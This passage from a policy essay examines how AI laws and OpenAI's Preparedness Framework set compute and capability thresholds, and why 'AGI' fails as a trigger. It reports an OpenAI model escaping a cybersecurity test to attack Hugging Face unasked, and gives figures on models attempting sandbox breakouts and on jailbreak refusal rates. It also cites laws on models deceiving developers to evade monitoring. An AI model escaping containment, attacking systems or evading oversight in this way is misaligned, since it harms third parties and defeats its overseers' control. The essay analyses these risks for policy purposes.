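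The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that 10²³ is typical of a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on a large data set. The figure is only a guide, so the rules may apply to a model below it and may exclude one above it that lacks significant generality. The law firm Freshfields gives the examples of software that only transcribes speech or sharpens images, which the rules exclude however much computing went into it.

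This is a sensible use of a proxy. The vague words remain the legal standard, but officials can use the figure to decide most cases and have to argue about the words only in unusual ones. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that shortly before the rules took effect in August 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³, with another 126 possibly above it.

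The Act uses the figure of 10²⁵ in a similar way, to identify models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Commission explains as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has these capabilities. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can try to show that the model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing if its capabilities or impact are as great.

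New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures as SB 53 and largely the same wording. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover only models "designed for generality of output", and neither defines generality. The missing definition hardly matters at 10²⁶ operations, because few companies would use that much computation on a model that could do only one thing.

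### What the count misses

The computing needed to train a model with a given dangerous ability can fall as training methods improve. Suppose it halves every year, and that the first model able to help a novice make a biological weapon takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The California and New York laws would cover that model. A year later, a rival model could match it with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside both laws. After four years, 10²⁵ operations would be enough, and the model would no longer exceed the EU's threshold either.

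Legislators expected some of this. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. But the review is supposed to ensure that "frontier model" still refers to models at the frontier, and the EU's thresholds are supposed to "reflect the state of the art". As the best models use more computing, both aims will tend to raise the thresholds, even though greater efficiency reduces the computing needed for a model with a given dangerous ability.

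Lawmakers therefore have to choose whether the thresholds track the most advanced models or the dangerous ones. A model that could help someone make a weapon last year can still do so after a better model comes out, although defenders may have had time to prepare. In SB 53's findings, the legislature partly concedes that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, which may then require more legislation.

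A count of training operations also misses improvements made after training, such as the change of harness that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Developers can also *distil* a large model by training a much smaller one to imitate its outputs, which gives the smaller model some of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computing. The first version of New York's law covered distilled models, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the final version does not.

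Cooley also describes a change in which companies count as large. The original law applied to those that had spent over $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and over $100 million in total, while the final law uses revenue. A new company that has raised $2 billion, spent most of it on chips and sold nothing yet would have counted as large under the original law but doesn't under the final one.

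Compute still suits California's purpose. When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on the first two. Outsiders can't see the operations, but they can estimate them from the number of chips and how long they ran. Compute does worst as a measure of danger, which the department doesn't specifically have to consider.

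That would be a serious fault if passing 10²⁶ led to a ban, but it mostly leads to paperwork and further checks. Under SB 53, a large developer above that figure must write down how it will recognise dangerous abilities, including which thresholds it will use. As in the town by the river, people use the early sign to start preparing and a later one to decide when to act.

### Testing for one ability at a time

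OpenAI had been writing such thresholds since December 2023, when it first published its *Preparedness Framework*. The second version covers three kinds of ability: those related to biological and chemical weapons, those related to digital weapons, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. For each kind, OpenAI describes how severe harm might come about and sets measurable thresholds.

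According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical threshold if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws and turn them into "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the defenders don't know about yet. The second is to plan a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, when someone has told it no more than the general goal.

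This threshold is much easier to apply than "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An expert can give the model a well-protected web browser and see whether it breaks in. The threshold also bears on whether people can define an ability before they know how to build it, because OpenAI wrote most of these definitions years before any model came close to meeting them. Nobody had to explain hacking before defining the threshold, and the definition didn't help anyone build a model that could hack.

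But the words "many", "hardened" and "critical" leave a lot of room for interpretation, as one incident showed. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At that point, OpenAI had not classed any model as Critical.

In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the model had outsmarted its creators, exploited an unknown flaw in OpenAI's own code, escaped and attacked another company. He thought that if this didn't meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Fortune also reports that the threshold might require something more severe, such as taking control of a computer's operating system at its deepest level.

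Both readings are defensible. One break-in is not "many" systems, and people can disagree about whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. The other route to Critical seems closer to what happened, but it describes a model carrying out a goal somebody gave it, and nobody had asked this one to attack Hugging Face. Most people would find the incident more worrying for that reason, but the wording doesn't address unrequested attacks.

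### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Astra, a separate model, was not involved in the attack. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after its latest tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Without waiting for confirmation, it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and set up monitoring of the model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour.

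On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

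Experts also gave Astra a hardened browser and operating system. It found a series of flaws in the browser that let it run commands on a computer as soon as someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

These results are alarming, but they don't exactly match the threshold's wording. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems. OpenAI also summarised the threshold as an ability to attack systems "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition than working without human intervention. The company had to use its own judgement to decide whether the results met the threshold, and it erred on the side of caution.

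A threshold can be quite vague and still be useful if it is applied cautiously. No tester can prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt or tool might bring it out. A rule that applies only once someone has proved the danger will therefore tend to apply late. In August, OpenAI's rule applied as soon as the company could no longer show that the model was safe, 25 days before it reached a conclusion.

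False alarms also have drawbacks. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back one large training run until 28 August. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and it warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems.

It is more troubling that the same company wrote the threshold, ran the tests, decided when Astra had crossed the threshold, and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted after the 2025 revision that the framework still did not specify responses to Critical models. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*,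 OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework.

OpenAI published some figures to support its decision. In one test, it simulated the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and gave the models a chance to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. On a set of prompts designed to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time and Sol 59 per cent. OpenAI relied on other safeguards to catch the roughly one in twelve cases where Astra did not refuse.

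State law gives these private thresholds some force. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's law allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. But a company can rewrite its thresholds. California requires it to publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but doesn't require anyone to approve the reasons.

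Despite these faults, the threshold helped OpenAI make decisions in a way that "AGI" did not. By the time Astra launched, two days after OpenAI classed it as Critical, the company had delayed parts of the model's development and restricted its release without needing to decide whether it was AGI. The launch set off an argument about that question, which the published evidence could not settle.

### What a list leaves out

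The objection to these thresholds is that people can write them only for dangers they have thought of. General intelligence is worrying because a machine with the breadth of human ability could do things nobody had listed.

OpenAI's own criteria make this worse, because it tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Requiring a risk to be measurable makes sense, since nobody can apply a threshold without a measurement, but it leaves out dangers that may be just as serious and can't be measured yet. OpenAI keeps some of the harder cases on a separate research list, including acting independently over long periods, underperforming on purpose in tests, and undermining safeguards. At least the last of these seems to describe part of what happened in July.

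The first version of the framework also had a Critical threshold for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off the framework's list of dangers, saying it didn't meet the criteria, and chose to handle it through rules on how people use its products, such as limits on political campaigning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. He accepted that society would also have to respond to persuasive machines, but didn't think that excused OpenAI.

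Abilities can also be dangerous in combination. A model that is fairly good at chemistry, impersonating people and moving money might be able to buy materials that a better chemist could not get. Ten abilities make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so testers can't examine every combination. A broad system is also more likely than a narrow one to have a dangerous combination.

This is the best argument for keeping generality in safety rules, but it supports paying attention to broad systems more than it supports a threshold at AGI. If a new model scored 90 per cent on the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, officials would have good reason to look harder at it, but they couldn't tell from the score whether to protect laboratories, banks or power stations. A threshold at AGI would also have missed Astra's hacking abilities, because a machine can be very dangerous while it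 still has large gaps in what it can do.

Compute thresholds answer part of the objection. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations falls under the rules whatever its capabilities, so its developer has to look for dangers before anyone knows what they are. Incident reports help with the dangers the developer misses. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and California's law both count it as an incident if a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around monitoring and thereby clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. This applies even if nobody foresaw what the model was trying to do. *S. 8828* gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, and California's law generally gives them 15 days.

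None of this would help with a new danger that first appears as a catastrophe. A threshold for general intelligence would help in that case only if it came early enough and led people to take precautions, such as not running the system at all, against harms they couldn't name. Few governments would accept such precautions for every broadly capable model, and by 2026 companies were selling many of these models.

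### When the ability is AI research

AI self-improvement is an unusual risk for OpenAI to list with hacking and biological weapons, because faster research doesn't injure anyone. OpenAI says self-improvement could make AI systems harder for people to control. It could also undermine the other thresholds. If new abilities arrive every month instead of every year, testers may not have time to write a threshold for one before a model passes it.

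This threshold could be set by pace, with a rule that applies once AI has doubled the speed of a company's research. But pace is a result, so it can be measured only after a delay, and it is a misleading measure. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a project that used to take 100 days takes 55, so the pace hasn't quite doubled. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, the pace would only just double. A company could also speed up a great deal without any help from AI by buying enough chips to shorten its experiments. Whoever applied the rule would have to separate the two effects, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

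The other way is to set the threshold by ability, at a system that can do what an AI researcher does. This partly brings back the difficulty of defining general intelligence. Researchers read papers, write software, choose which experiments to run, notice when a result is too good to be true and sometimes come up with a new idea. Nobody has a complete list of acceptable new ideas, as Deutsch pointed out about dark matter. An examiner could test the coding with a checker but would need experienced researchers to judge the rest, and they would disagree about some of it. If Deutsch is right that creating explanations is a single ability that covers every subject, a machine that could do all of this would be an AGI in his sense.

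The threshold is still narrower than "the breadth of ability that people have". An automated researcher wouldn't need to be able to cook, raise a child or sell shoes. It also wouldn't need much originality to speed up a field in which a lot of progress comes from careful engineering. OpenAI could also use cruder, earlier signs, such as the share of changes to its training software that no person has read. That share is easy to measure, but a manager could lower it by having people skim the changes.

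Generality still matters, because such a machine could help make up for its own gaps. An automated researcher that can't run a shop might design a successor that can. So an official who has avoided asking whether a machine is generally intelligent may still have to consider how long that machine would take to build one that is.
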